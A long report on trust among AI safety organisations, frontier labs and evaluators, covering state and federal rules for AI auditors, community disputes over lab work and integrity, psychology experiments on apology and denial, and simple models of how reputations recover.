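Several American states have begun to regulate evaluators. In September 2026 California passed SB 813, which lets organisations apply to a state agency for recognition as independent verification organisations if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require any AI company to use one. A companion law will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has started a pilot that may select up to five such verification organisations, and Virginia has asked a state commission whether the idea would work.

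Illinois went further in July with a law that, from 2028, will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit of how they assess catastrophic risks. This partly answers Gyges's objection about authority, because a lab will not be able to decline an audit the way it can decline METR's next visit. But if the lab chooses its auditor, auditors will have a reason to seem easy to work with, and the audits would also need the standard contracts that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

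The FRONTIER AI Act, a more demanding scheme introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. If it covered six companies, evaluators would have to complete 12 assessments a year. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks. At that pace, one team could complete about four assessments a year, so three teams would have to work without a break to cover research acceleration alone. Evaluators would need more staff to assess biological weapons, cyber attacks and security against theft.

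Strict licensing could leave too few evaluators to do the required work, while lax licensing could admit people who can handle the paperwork but lack the skill to find hidden flaws. Large consulting firms would probably cope best with the paperwork, but they are also the most likely to have other business with the labs. Personal connections within the field would affect licensing too. A draft federal bill from June would give most of the licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where Paul Christiano became head of safety. METR grew out of an organisation he founded. A licensing body would need rules on when officials must stand aside. It could start by issuing a small number of provisional licences, then check those evaluators' early work before labs had to rely on them.

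## What eroded trust across the cases, and how the community argues about it

Most of the complaints in the eight cases have one of five causes. For each cause, the table shows which of Mayer and colleagues' grounds for trust came into doubt.

| Cause | Main examples | What came into doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed interests | OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath; movement leaders' ties to Bankman-Fried; evaluators' past work for labs | Mostly integrity; in Epoch's case also benevolence towards the mathematicians |
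| Changed commitments | Anthropic's pledge to pause; OpenAI's promise of "employee-like access" | Integrity, and the ability to foresee what a promise would cost |
| Restrictions on speech | Exit agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic; OpenAI's dismissals; limits on what evaluators may publish | Benevolence towards staff, and integrity towards the public |
| Dependence on funders | FTX's unpaid grants; Good Ventures' withdrawal from some causes; Redwood's ties to Open Philanthropy | The funder's benevolence, and the integrity of recipients with a reason to please it |
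| Disputed procedure | Pace's investigation of Nonlinear; Omega's anonymous critiques; the Mintz inquiry; OpenAI's use of Claude | The ability and integrity of whoever ran the process |

Integrity was in doubt in every case in the table. Failures of ability alone caused much less bitterness. Redwood's unsuccessful project and the errors in Epoch AI's FrontierMath were embarrassing, but both organisations admitted them and outsiders could examine the work. Doubts about benevolence arose mainly where one side controlled the other's income.

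The causes also reinforce each other. A charity that depends on one donor has a reason not to ask about that donor's conduct, and Epoch's contract with OpenAI both hid an interest and restricted what Epoch could say. Some entries depend on whose account is right. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed did pass on its secrets, each side had reason to doubt the other's integrity.

### Disagreement about strategy

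Organisations can also lose trust in each other when nobody has hidden anything or broken a promise. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) describes a split between two camps. Camp A thinks somebody will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so a careful company or country should get there first. Camp B thinks nobody should be racing to build it. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Two years later Tegmark invited the heads of the American frontier labs to sign a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and none did.

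The split has a long history. Ngo's retrospective *What just happened?* traces the field's turn towards practical experiments to a paper with Amodei as lead author and, above all, to Paul Christiano's writings. Critics of that turn have long thought it made working at AI companies too easy to justify. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticised 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about the race between them. An EA Forum discussion, *Agrippa's Shortform*, considered ostracising safety researchers who work at labs. One objection was that far more people work on AI capabilities than on safety, so ostracism might turn the larger group against alignment.

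Many people whom Tegmark would probably put in Camp A did not recognise themselves in his description. A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* wanted global coordination, with safety research in case it failed, and thought a fairly responsible developer should not stop alone. An OpenAI employee declined to sign the superintelligence statement, arguing that superintelligence had no agreed definition and that a ban would probably drive development into secrecy, but encouraged colleagues who disagreed to sign. Tegmark had also heard from someone at a leading company who wanted to sign but feared for his career. Tegmark offered to hold employees' signatures until enough of their colleagues had agreed to sign too.

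These ordinary disagreements about politics and probability turn into accusations of bad faith because each side's conduct is hard to defend on the other's assumptions. Suppose an engineer at a lab believes that nobody can stop AI development and that her work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. A campaigner believes a treaty would prevent catastrophe, which is otherwise 80% likely. He also thinks respected safety researchers make labs look responsible, which lowers the chance of a treaty from 30% to 25%.

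By the campaigner's figures, the engineer's job raises the chance of catastrophe from 56% to 60%. He cannot see why a decent person would do that, so he concludes she does it for the salary. She thinks he is attacking one of the few things that reduce the danger and suspects he mainly wants attention, though both could be sincere.

Something similar happened in the comments under Tegmark's post. One commenter said readers should stop treating Camp A's position as merely a view, and compared it to statisticians' arguments that smoking does not cause cancer. Another called the middle position, which supports both safety research and efforts to stop the race, "fake", and guessed that almost nobody who claimed to hold it deserved funding on that basis. An opponent replied that a picture of 12 fake people and 8 real ones is not a picture "of fake people". On the other side, a Camp A sympathiser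 complained that Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan for an international ban left the hard diplomacy to the reader, and wondered in passing whether the vagueness was intentional.

Raemon, who works on LessWrong, thought the distinction mattered but that Tegmark's title would harden it by asking readers to choose a side. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, also describes his framing as counterproductive. They have a point, because the two-camp description leaves no obvious place for someone who thinks a treaty is desirable but unlikely. Still, the person who shared Tegmark's post on the EA Forum had already stopped identifying as an effective altruist because most of the movement's money and influence seemed to be in Camp A.

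Money and status give some grounds for suspicion. In a 2026 discussion of Ngo's criticisms of the field, a member of a Prague research group recalled that in 2023 the group had thought of several ways to make language models more capable and had chosen not to pursue them. It received almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since grown. The researcher argued that pay and status change what people believe as well as what they say, and that clever people just produce cleverer justifications. Ngo similarly wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that rationalists and effective altruists avoid thinking about how incentives skew their judgement. He regretted accepting an offer from an alignment organisation without thinking harder about this.

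If they are right, a lab employee can be honest and still be biased, which is a reason to give the employee's opinion of the lab less weight. Campaigners have incentives too, since their supporters may reward alarm.

The head of an Anthropic research team replied to Ngo by trying to restate his complaint in its most reasonable form. In this version, even useful safety research lends credibility to the label "AI safety", which other people then use to protect worse work. The two could argue about whether this happens without either accusing the other of dishonesty.

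### Respectability and frankness

Campaigners and insiders also affect each other's reputations. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the field has mostly worked from inside labs, governments and think tanks, though some groups now organise protests and hunger strikes. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, objected that some safety advocates still see certain AI companies as "good guys" when all of them are in the same race. The researcher Anton Leicht opposed building a popular movement, partly because officials might associate reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

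In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist linked to Stop AI. Both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. After such an incident, an insider may avoid campaigners only to protect their access to officials, but campaigners can easily see this as cowardice.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that policy organisations care too much about respectability. He thinks most officials have never heard of the risk of extinction and need somebody to tell them about it plainly. Conjecture, which he co-founded, had earlier accused many people in the field of lying about their beliefs. That accusation prompted *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue between Habryka and a former Conjecture employee who had moved to Washington.

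The former employee used to agree with Conjecture, but had become more sympathetic to people who work with governments. They had heard of someone whose congressional office took them less seriously after they mentioned extinction. An AI takeover also took a long time to explain, and they were often tempted to mention it only briefly and then concentrate on terrorists and biological weapons, which were real risks and easier to connect to the policies they recommended.

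Habryka sympathised with this. He was much more critical of policy staff who asked their friends to hide that they knew each other or had ties to effective altruism. He thought the public had good reason to want to know about such ties after FTX, and he warned that people caught hiding a connection find it extremely hard to win back trust. The distinction seems right, because officials who hear mostly about biological weapons can still ask what else worries the speaker, but they have no reason to ask whether three advisers are close friends if they don't know about the friendship.

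A quarrel in 2026 shows how such charges can be aimed at the wrong people. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accused Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of playing down their concerns to gain political advantage. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that Holden Karnofsky had publicly estimated a 50% chance of doom, and that Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going very badly. Alexander in turn accused MIRI and some campaigners of sabotaging every strategy except their own.

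Buck Shlegeris thought both were wrong. In his view, parts of Bensinger's description fitted Anthropic's leaders but not the people who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, and Bensinger had probably spent less than 40 hours talking to those people. Bensinger apologised for his sloppy and sarcastic wording, and said he thought effective altruism's overall effect on AI risk was probably positive, though he was very unsure. Alexander withdrew his claim about MIRI's strategy.

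Much of the disagreement had come from not saying who was being accused, but some remained. Another participant maintained that the description roughly fitted Anthropic's leadership and the heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He and Shlegeris each asked ChatGPT whether Ajeya Cotra had once held similar views, but they worded the question differently and came away with opposite impressions.

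### Whether to assume good faith

The community's arguments about criticism are recorded mostly on LessWrong and the EA Forum, which gives a skewed picture. Few people write long posts about partnerships that went smoothly, and the same writers appear repeatedly, above all Habryka, who also runs the organisation behind LessWrong. University researchers long kept their distance. Transformer reported that one of them, Naomi Saphra, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. Some criticism may be hard to find even on the EA Forum, because the site gives less prominence to posts about the community. One user suspected that this affects critical posts more than others.

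The main argument for high trust is that it saves effort. In the comments on *What just happened*, Ngo described trying to judge a claim that Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, had made about MIRI's strategy. He suspected Dai of exaggerating to support a broader point, so he had to do what he called "somewhat adversarial cognition" to decide how much to believe. Checking every colleague's statements this way would leave little time for research.

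In an older LessWrong exchange about criticising well-funded organisations, one writer gave a fuller defence of good faith, arguing that people who have developed an unusual view over several years often look dishonest to those who have not yet understood it. The writer had taken a couple of years to agree with some of a critic's doubts about the charity evaluator GiveWell. The writer also admitted sleeping badly during hostile arguments, and thought it unsurprising if organisations under constant criticism learned to ignore it.

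The other writer answered that "assume good faith", taken literally, means believing that nobody is obscuring the truth, which is implausible when billions of dollars are at stake. Habryka raised similar worries in *Paranoia rules everything around me*, arguing that in many areas people now make worse decisions despite having more information. In *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, a builder of LessWrong worried that AI companies might absorb the alignment community, and compared the experience to working for a company with a gullible chief executive.

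FTX is the best evidence for those who want more scrutiny, because the community vouched for Bankman-Fried without examining his business. But it doesn't show that everyone needs the same scrutiny. Two researchers who exchange drafts can rely on goodwill, since a betrayal would do them little harm. A donor who supports dozens of charities can do far more damage, and answering questions would be little burden for them.

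### Specific charges or patterns

When Ngo criticised Mikhail Samin's post about Anthropic, he wanted fewer and better-supported charges, whereas Samin wanted readers to consider the incidents together. The two writers in the older exchange had a similar disagreement. One defended assuming good faith and welcomed criticism that was clear enough to act on, but feared that accusations nobody could ever settle would lower trust and might harm innocent people. The other thought such standards would silence people who were right, and argued that a community could, like courts, decline to assume good faith, but without courts' harsh punishments, which give people more reason to hide things.

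They also disagreed about language. The defender objected to using legal terms such as "fraud", because readers associate them with fines and prison even if the critic wants nobody punished.

How much a pattern of incidents proves depends on where the incidents come from. Suppose that each of five incidents is twice as likely to occur at a dishonest company as at an honest one. If they are independent, they multiply the odds of dishonesty by 32. If all five stories come from one former employee with a grudge, they may do little more than double the odds. And if a critic picked the five worst incidents from several hundred, they may prove almost nothing, since an honest company's worst five could look just as bad.

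Samin's comparison of Anthropic's policy versions does well on this test, because anyone can count the changes he left out. The test also supports Ngo's demand for precision, since readers can't tell whether incidents are independent if a critic describes them vaguely.

In *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*, Alfour and Habryka agreed on a more modest safeguard, that readers should be able to find a response easily when somebody makes a clearly wrong claim on LessWrong. This makes it less dangerous to publish an accusation before it is certain, as long as the accused can answer.

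### Private or public

The defender of good faith also thought people speak more frankly in private, but acknowledged the other side's fear that powerful groups use private conversations to collude. As a compromise, the writer proposed that the parties begin in private but expect to publish either the conversation or a summary that both accept. Either could veto publication, but if they seemed to be using the veto to hide misconduct, others could break the confidence. Everyone would know this rule in advance, so breaking the confidence would do less damage to the reputation of whoever did it.

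This might suit two organisations of similar power. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they exchanged test results before publishing them. It would be much riskier for someone like Alice or Chloe, because a frightened employee cannot rely on a promise of confidentiality that others may break in anger.

The other writer said that evidence that people listen to private criticism would be a reason to write less of it in public. In the FTX case, according to *The New Yorker*, a warning about Bankman-Fried in the leaders' private group got little response. But private warnings that work leave no public record, so nobody knows how often they work.

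### The 2025 argument about integrity

Transformer reported that a network of political committees launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development. Later that year, a LessWrong user wrote that they were proud to belong to the AI safety community, whatever such committees said about it, as long as it kept to high standards of integrity and honour. Someone, apparently Habryka, replied that the community had no particular claim to either, and asked the user not to "claim valor we/you don't have".

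Another user asked him to compare the community with nine other groups, including political parties, university departments and religions. He thought only AI companies and the American military called for more suspicion. He was judging how likely someone was to try, deliberately and skilfully, to mislead you, which is only one part of integrity. He thought people in AI safety were unusually capable of carrying out plans, and that too many of them would justify deception by its results.

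His evidence was mainly examples. He cited FTX and Leverage, a research group with links to the community, and named Altman and Amodei as outliers without saying in that exchange what either had done. He also claimed that people had started dubious projects to attract FTX's money and were still producing poor research to please Open Philanthropy. He estimated that about half of the community worked at AI labs, and argued that leaving the labs out would make the community look better than it was. He based his opinion of political parties partly on a report about election strategy, which surprised him because it showed how little the parties did to find messages that win votes.

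The main reply came from someone who had been in the community for ten years and could not recall seeing people make such plans. Their organisation explained AI risk to policymakers and tested its explanations on volunteers, but was also open about its uncertainties. The commenter checked arguments against AI by asking whether they would have accepted the same argument for shutting down social media. They thought FTX and Leverage were too extreme to show that deception was routine. Habryka agreed that he had not shown that his examples were representative. Another commenter suspected that self-deception was more common than deliberate lying, because people stop questioning a claim once it becomes useful to them.

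Neither side had measured, even roughly, how common deception is. An honest person may see little of it in ten years because deceivers do not invite honest people to their meetings. Habryka investigates complaints and hears about many disputes, so he may overestimate it. He also made exceptions to his rating of the whole community. When someone asked about the AI Futures Project, known for its forecast *AI 2027*, he said that it did very little of this kind of thing, though somewhat more as it dealt with policymakers. By his own account, a funder or job-seeker who applied the community rating to the project would misjudge it.

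## Which repairs worked

Nobody in that argument could say how often people in AI safety deceive each other. Researchers know more about what helps after a breach of trust, because psychologists can stage one in a laboratory and vary what the guilty party says next. Their results suggest that candour does not always help.

### Apologies and denials

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. They asked 200 students, most of them studying for graduate business degrees, to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the candidate that her references had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. In one version she had not known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence. In the other she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity.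 The candidate then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

The apology generally worked better after the mistake, and the denial worked better after the deliberate offence. This pattern appeared in the students' ratings of her integrity, their willingness to hire her and the responsibilities they would give her. It did not appear in their ratings of her competence or on a general scale of willingness to take a risk on her.

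Kim and colleagues think apologies work better after mistakes than after fraud because people interpret evidence about competence and honesty differently. People take one excellent performance as evidence of competence, and may dismiss a later failure as a bad day. But they take one theft as evidence of dishonesty, and later honesty does little to change their minds, because thieves also behave well when somebody is watching. An apology confirms that the person did it. This does little harm after a mistake, when the promise to do better is believable, but it causes most of the damage to trust after a fraud.

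In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the candidate was guilty or innocent. They trusted her less if the ruling contradicted what she had said, so a guilty candidate was generally trusted more if she had apologised than if she had denied the offence. However, when the offence was deliberate, a false denial left her almost as trusted as an apology did on most measures. Kim and colleagues called this irrational and suggested that managers should deliberately reward honesty or penalise lying more heavily. Neither apology nor denial repaired trust completely. Ratings were higher than those a separate group gave straight after hearing the accusation, but generally lower than the ratings that group gave before hearing it.

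Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, used a similar interview with 204 employees in Switzerland, but tested only a failure of competence. Participants again trusted the candidate more after an apology than after a denial. Some good news about the candidate then raised trust after either response, but trust remained higher after the apology.

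*Is Trust for Sale?* reports two experiments in which financial compensation repaired trust after a failure of competence but not after one of integrity. Paying victims more than they had lost did not help further. Effective Ventures' $26.8 million settlement with the FTX estate was therefore unlikely to satisfy critics who wanted to know whether leaders had ignored warnings.

The experiments also show that the description of an offence matters a great deal, since the accountant's tax return was equally wrong in both versions. Organisations in the AI safety cases usually apologised for something close to a lapse of competence, even when their critics doubted their integrity. Altman said he had not known about OpenAI's exit terms, Epoch called its silence towards its mathematicians a mistake, and an Anthropic employee attributed his colleagues' overconfident statements about the RSP to poor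 judgement. Each description may be accurate, but describing an offence this way also makes an apology most effective, so listeners should look for evidence of what people knew at the time.

### Promises and lies

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, measured trust by whether people passed money to an unseen partner. In each of seven rounds, 262 students received $6 and could keep it or pass it on. Money they passed tripled to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return. The experimenters had invented the partner and set it to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the others. Before those first two rounds, half the students also received notes falsely promising to return $12. Before the third round, some students received a promise to return $9 every time, some an apology, some both and some neither.

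Among students who had not received the false notes, the promise raised the chance of passing in the third round by 58 percentage points. By the sixth round, the partner's fair conduct had won over students who had received no promise, so the promise's effect had shrunk to 7 points, which could easily be chance. The apology had no significant effect on recovery.

The lies did more lasting damage. In the sixth round, after seeing the partner act fairly three times, students who had received the false notes and no later message were still 36 points less likely to pass than students who had received no messages at all. Among students who had already received false promises, a new promise raised the chance of passing in the third round by only about 7 points. Schweitzer and colleagues concluded that trust never fully recovers from deception. They extrapolated "never" from a short game between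 strangers, but a promise clearly does much less to restore trust when it comes from someone who has just broken two others.

The evidence on apologies is mixed. *Apologies Repair Trust via Perceived Trustworthiness and Negative Emotions* cites experiments with similar games in which people trusted their partner more after receiving an apology. The wording of the apologies may explain some of the difference. Schweitzer and colleagues deliberately used an apology without a promise, and it also offered no explanation or compensation, whereas the accountant's apology included an assurance about the future. Perhaps people respond mainly to that assurance.

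Explanations have a better record. *To justify or excuse?*, a statistical review of 54 samples, found that they strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and how they responded to it. Excuses, which blame circumstances, worked better than justifications, which defend the decision itself. Epoch first offered an excuse for its silence, saying that its contract had prevented disclosure, while Karnofsky mostly justified Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. This evidence suggests that his defence was less likely than an excuse to calm people down, but his gave critics a full argument to examine, which may be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on Anthropic again.

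### How far the experiments apply to organisations

Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) compared denial and apology by a company in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*. They gave 282 students in Sweden invented newspaper articles about an energy firm whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. Some articles said the claims were unproven, while others included a still from what they described as hidden-camera footage of an official accepting a bribe.

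When the evidence was weak, students rated the firm's integrity at 3.6 out of 7 after a denial and 2.4 after an apology. Fuoli and colleagues expected an apology to do better when footage provided strong evidence, but denial still scored higher, at 3.2 to 2.4. With strong evidence, however, denial no longer made students significantly more willing to rely on the firm. Even after a denial, the integrity scores were below the middle of the scale, so students still distrusted the firm, though less than after an apology.

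Other studies of organisations make it less clear which repair works best. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, called apology a "double-edged sword". An apology helped restore trust because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal, but it also reduced trust, apparently because it accepted responsibility. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared the effects of six approaches on customers and found apology and denial the most effective, which gives managers little basis for choosing between the two.

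These experiments measured how people react to one statement about a stranger or an unfamiliar firm, usually within an hour. People in AI safety have often known each other for years. They read contracts, compare versions of policies and talk to former staff, so a false denial is much riskier. After Altman said he had not known about the exit terms, company papers bearing his signature cast doubt on his statement. Trust was also easier to regain in the money game because students saw what their partner would have done even when they refused to pass money. A funder that stops supporting a charity usually learns less about its later conduct.

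The finding that deception does more damage than failure alone is the most likely to carry over to AI safety organisations. It doesn't depend on how a particular apology was worded, and it fits the cases in this report, since Redwood's failed project and Epoch's faulty problems caused less bitterness than hidden interests did. The success of denial doesn't justify recommending it, because by O'Neill's standard a guilty company that persuades people of its innocence makes their trust less well placed.

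Gillespie and Dietz (2009), in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure*, argued that repairing trust in an organisation differs from repairing it between two people. Employees judge an organisation by its leaders, culture, strategy and procedures, among other things, and any of these may have contributed to the failure. They proposed four stages of repair: an immediate response, a diagnosis of the causes, reforms, and an evaluation of whether the reforms worked. An apology from a chief executive belongs to the first stage, and the other three must still follow. OpenAI, for instance, also had to change the documents that let it cancel equity, and to contact everyone who had signed them.

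Effective Ventures went through most of these stages after FTX collapsed. However, it kept the lawyers' detailed findings private and does not seem to have published an evaluation of its reforms. Gillespie and Dietz accept that openness can reduce trust in an organisation at first, but expect defensiveness to reduce it more in the long run. None of the experiments on apology and denial lasted long enough to test this.

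Evidence from real organisations is thinner. In *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey studied a British utility company after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. They examined the merits of open investigations, accurate explanations, apologies, penance and reform. Reuters Events also cites Severn Trent, a British utility, as having recovered from a deception scandal. Such cases suggest that recovery is possible even after a failure of integrity. But when a company tries several remedies together, its recovery cannot show which of them worked.

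### Reputations that outlast their members

Organisations in a small field also share a reputation. An official who hears about a new AI safety charity knows little about its staff, so they may judge it partly by what people linked to effective altruism have done before. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996).

In Tirole's model, outsiders see only part of each member's record and infer the rest from the group's past conduct. If the group has a bad reputation, they place little trust even in an honest newcomer. Newcomers therefore gain less by staying honest, and some people who would have behaved well in a trusted group cheat. Their cheating sustains the group's bad reputation after the original offenders have left. Brief misconduct can therefore do permanent damage, and a short clean-up may not reverse it, because outsiders continue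 to meet members with tainted records.

Many people in AI safety would probably stay honest without any reward, so the trap may be weaker there. But the model helps explain why replacing a board does not restore trust by itself. Everyone who was on Effective Ventures' boards when FTX collapsed has left, yet their successors inherited the suspicion. Outsiders rely less on a group's reputation when they can see individual records more clearly, so Effective Ventures' decision to make its projects independent should help. Each project will have its own board and accounts that donors can check.

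### How many kept promises make up for one breach

A simple calculation gives a sense of how long recovery might take. Suppose reliable organisations keep 95% of their promises and unreliable ones keep 60%. An observer is 90% sure that a particular organisation is reliable, which means odds of 9 to 1. If it then breaks a promise, the odds fall to 1.125 to 1, because an unreliable organisation is eight times as likely to break one (40% against 5%). The observer is now only about 53% sure.

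Each promise the organisation keeps after that multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. The observer's confidence rises to 64%, 74%, 82% and 88% over the first four kept in a row, and passes 90% with the fifth. If outsiders can check only half the promises, the organisation has to keep about ten for them to see five.

The number of kept promises needed to restore trust depends heavily on the kind of promise. If reliable organisations keep an easy promise 99% of the time and unreliable ones keep it 90% of the time, each kept promise multiplies the odds that an organisation is reliable by only 1.1. The observer would need to see 22 such promises kept to regain the lost confidence. The kind of breach matters too. If 1% of reliable organisations would tell a particular lie, against 40% of unreliable ones, the lie would cut the observer's confidence from 90% to about 18%. The observer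 would then need to see nine ordinary promises kept to pass 90% again. This resembles what Kim and colleagues found, because people treat a dishonest act as something that reliable people almost never do.

The model assumes that an organisation is permanently reliable or unreliable, so it cannot represent real reform, or a good organisation that declines after its best staff leave. It also treats promises as independent and equally important, whereas a cunning organisation might keep twenty small ones so that people trust it with a large one. Finally, it ignores the possibility that an organisation may choose which half of its promises outsiders can check. If the organisation picks the ones it was always going to keep, outsiders will learn almost nothing from checking them.

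Observers may also disagree about whether an organisation has kept its word. Epoch ran the independent test of o3 it had promised, but on questions that OpenAI had already seen, so one observer might consider the promise kept and another might consider it broken. Anthropic's changes to the RSP raise a similar difficulty, because the model cannot represent a promise that a company withdraws under its own rules.

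### What each remedy offered

Organisations in the eight cases tried five main remedies. The table gives one example of each.

| Remedy and example | What the organisation admitted | What outsiders could check | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Apology:** Epoch, over FrontierMath | Its mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work | Very little, because it promised only to "strive" for transparency | Published the terms of OpenAI's access within days |
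| **Public account:** Anthropic, on dropping its pledge to pause | It had expected clearer evidence of danger and faster action by governments | The old and new policies, but not the internal discussions | Published marked-up comparisons for three later revisions |
| **Release from restrictions:** OpenAI, over its exit agreements | The provision for cancelling equity should never have existed | Former staff could say whether OpenAI had released them | Dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, for disputed reasons |
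| **New rules:** Effective Ventures, after FTX | Little about the alleged warnings | The stated policies and changes of board members, but not how well staff apply the donor checks | Decided to make its projects independent and close |
| **Joint review:** METR's study of research at Anthropic | No fault, since agreeing to a review does not imply one | METR's conclusions, but not most of its best evidence | Promised its own analysis of where it stood under the RSP |

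Epoch's apology was useful mainly because Epoch followed it with firmer promises. Its promise to "strive" for transparency was too vague for anyone to show that Epoch had broken it, but readers could check whether its next project disclosed the funding and data access.

A public account can also give critics better evidence against the organisation. Karnofsky's admission that the pledge to pause had put pressure on Anthropic's judgement of its own models probably reduced trust in the company somewhat, but it let readers judge the company more accurately.

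Releasing former employees from restrictions on speaking directly reverses part of the harm and makes each of them a possible source. But OpenAI's release was incomplete because it did not cover mutual agreements. It also did nothing for current staff, whom the later dismissals may have made more cautious.

New rules can improve conduct without an admission of wrongdoing. Nonlinear rejected the accusations against it but promised to change its living and pay arrangements. If it keeps that promise, later employees will have more protection, whichever account of the past is true. But the change gives the two former employees no acknowledgement, and outsiders would have to ask current staff whether Nonlinear follows its new rules.

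Joint reviews were best at uncovering what an organisation had not told the public. The clearest example is METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated the pace of its research. Such a review can succeed even if it lowers trust in the company, because readers learn to discount a statement they had believed.

### Changed conduct and returning trust

Epoch provides the clearest evidence of changed conduct. Since its apology, it has described OpenAI's access on its results pages, disclosed a payment from xAI, and warned readers about errors in FrontierMath before it had finished counting them. The evidence that trust returned is weaker. Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant in October 2026 shows that Epoch's main funder still relies on it, but the funder may never have lost confidence. There seems to be no public evidence of how many of the mathematicians Epoch let down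 would work for it again.

Redwood's case fits the laboratory finding that people forgive failures of competence more easily than failures of integrity. Its adversarial training project disappointed even its own staff, but by 2026 METR was working with Redwood on the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI had let both organisations examine sensitive records. Other specialists evidently valued Redwood's technical judgement. Their willingness to work with Redwood does not show whether Omega's anonymous contributors changed their minds, or whether Redwood's former employees now think better of its management.

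OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel former employees' equity. That was a real change, but it is harder to tell whether it made safety researchers trust the company more. METR, Apollo and two other evaluators signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, but they may have done so to get access to its models. As Mayer and colleagues pointed out, people can cooperate without trust. It would be better evidence of trust if an evaluator accepted an important statement from OpenAI that it could not check, though an evaluator that did this might be doing its job badly.

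Anthropic now makes most changes to the RSP easier to trace, but there is little evidence that people who felt misled about the pledge to pause have regained their confidence. Mowshowitz expected the change to the pledge to make Anthropic's later promises less believable. Investors' enthusiasm for its shares doesn't contradict him, since they may trust the company to make money without trusting it to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not seem to have published a second round of mutual tests, which would at least have shown that both still found the arrangement worthwhile.

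There is also no evidence on whether the repairs worked for Effective Ventures or Nonlinear. Effective Ventures reformed its controls but did not grant Kagan's request for a public inquiry, and nothing suggests that the reforms satisfied her. Donors who still support its former projects may trust the new managers or simply value the work. People who believed the accusations against Nonlinear may have changed their minds because of its long reply or its new rules, or may not have changed them at all.

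Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Epoch could ask everyone who wrote problems for FrontierMath whether they would work for Epoch again, have someone independent count the answers, and publish the result along with the number who did not reply.
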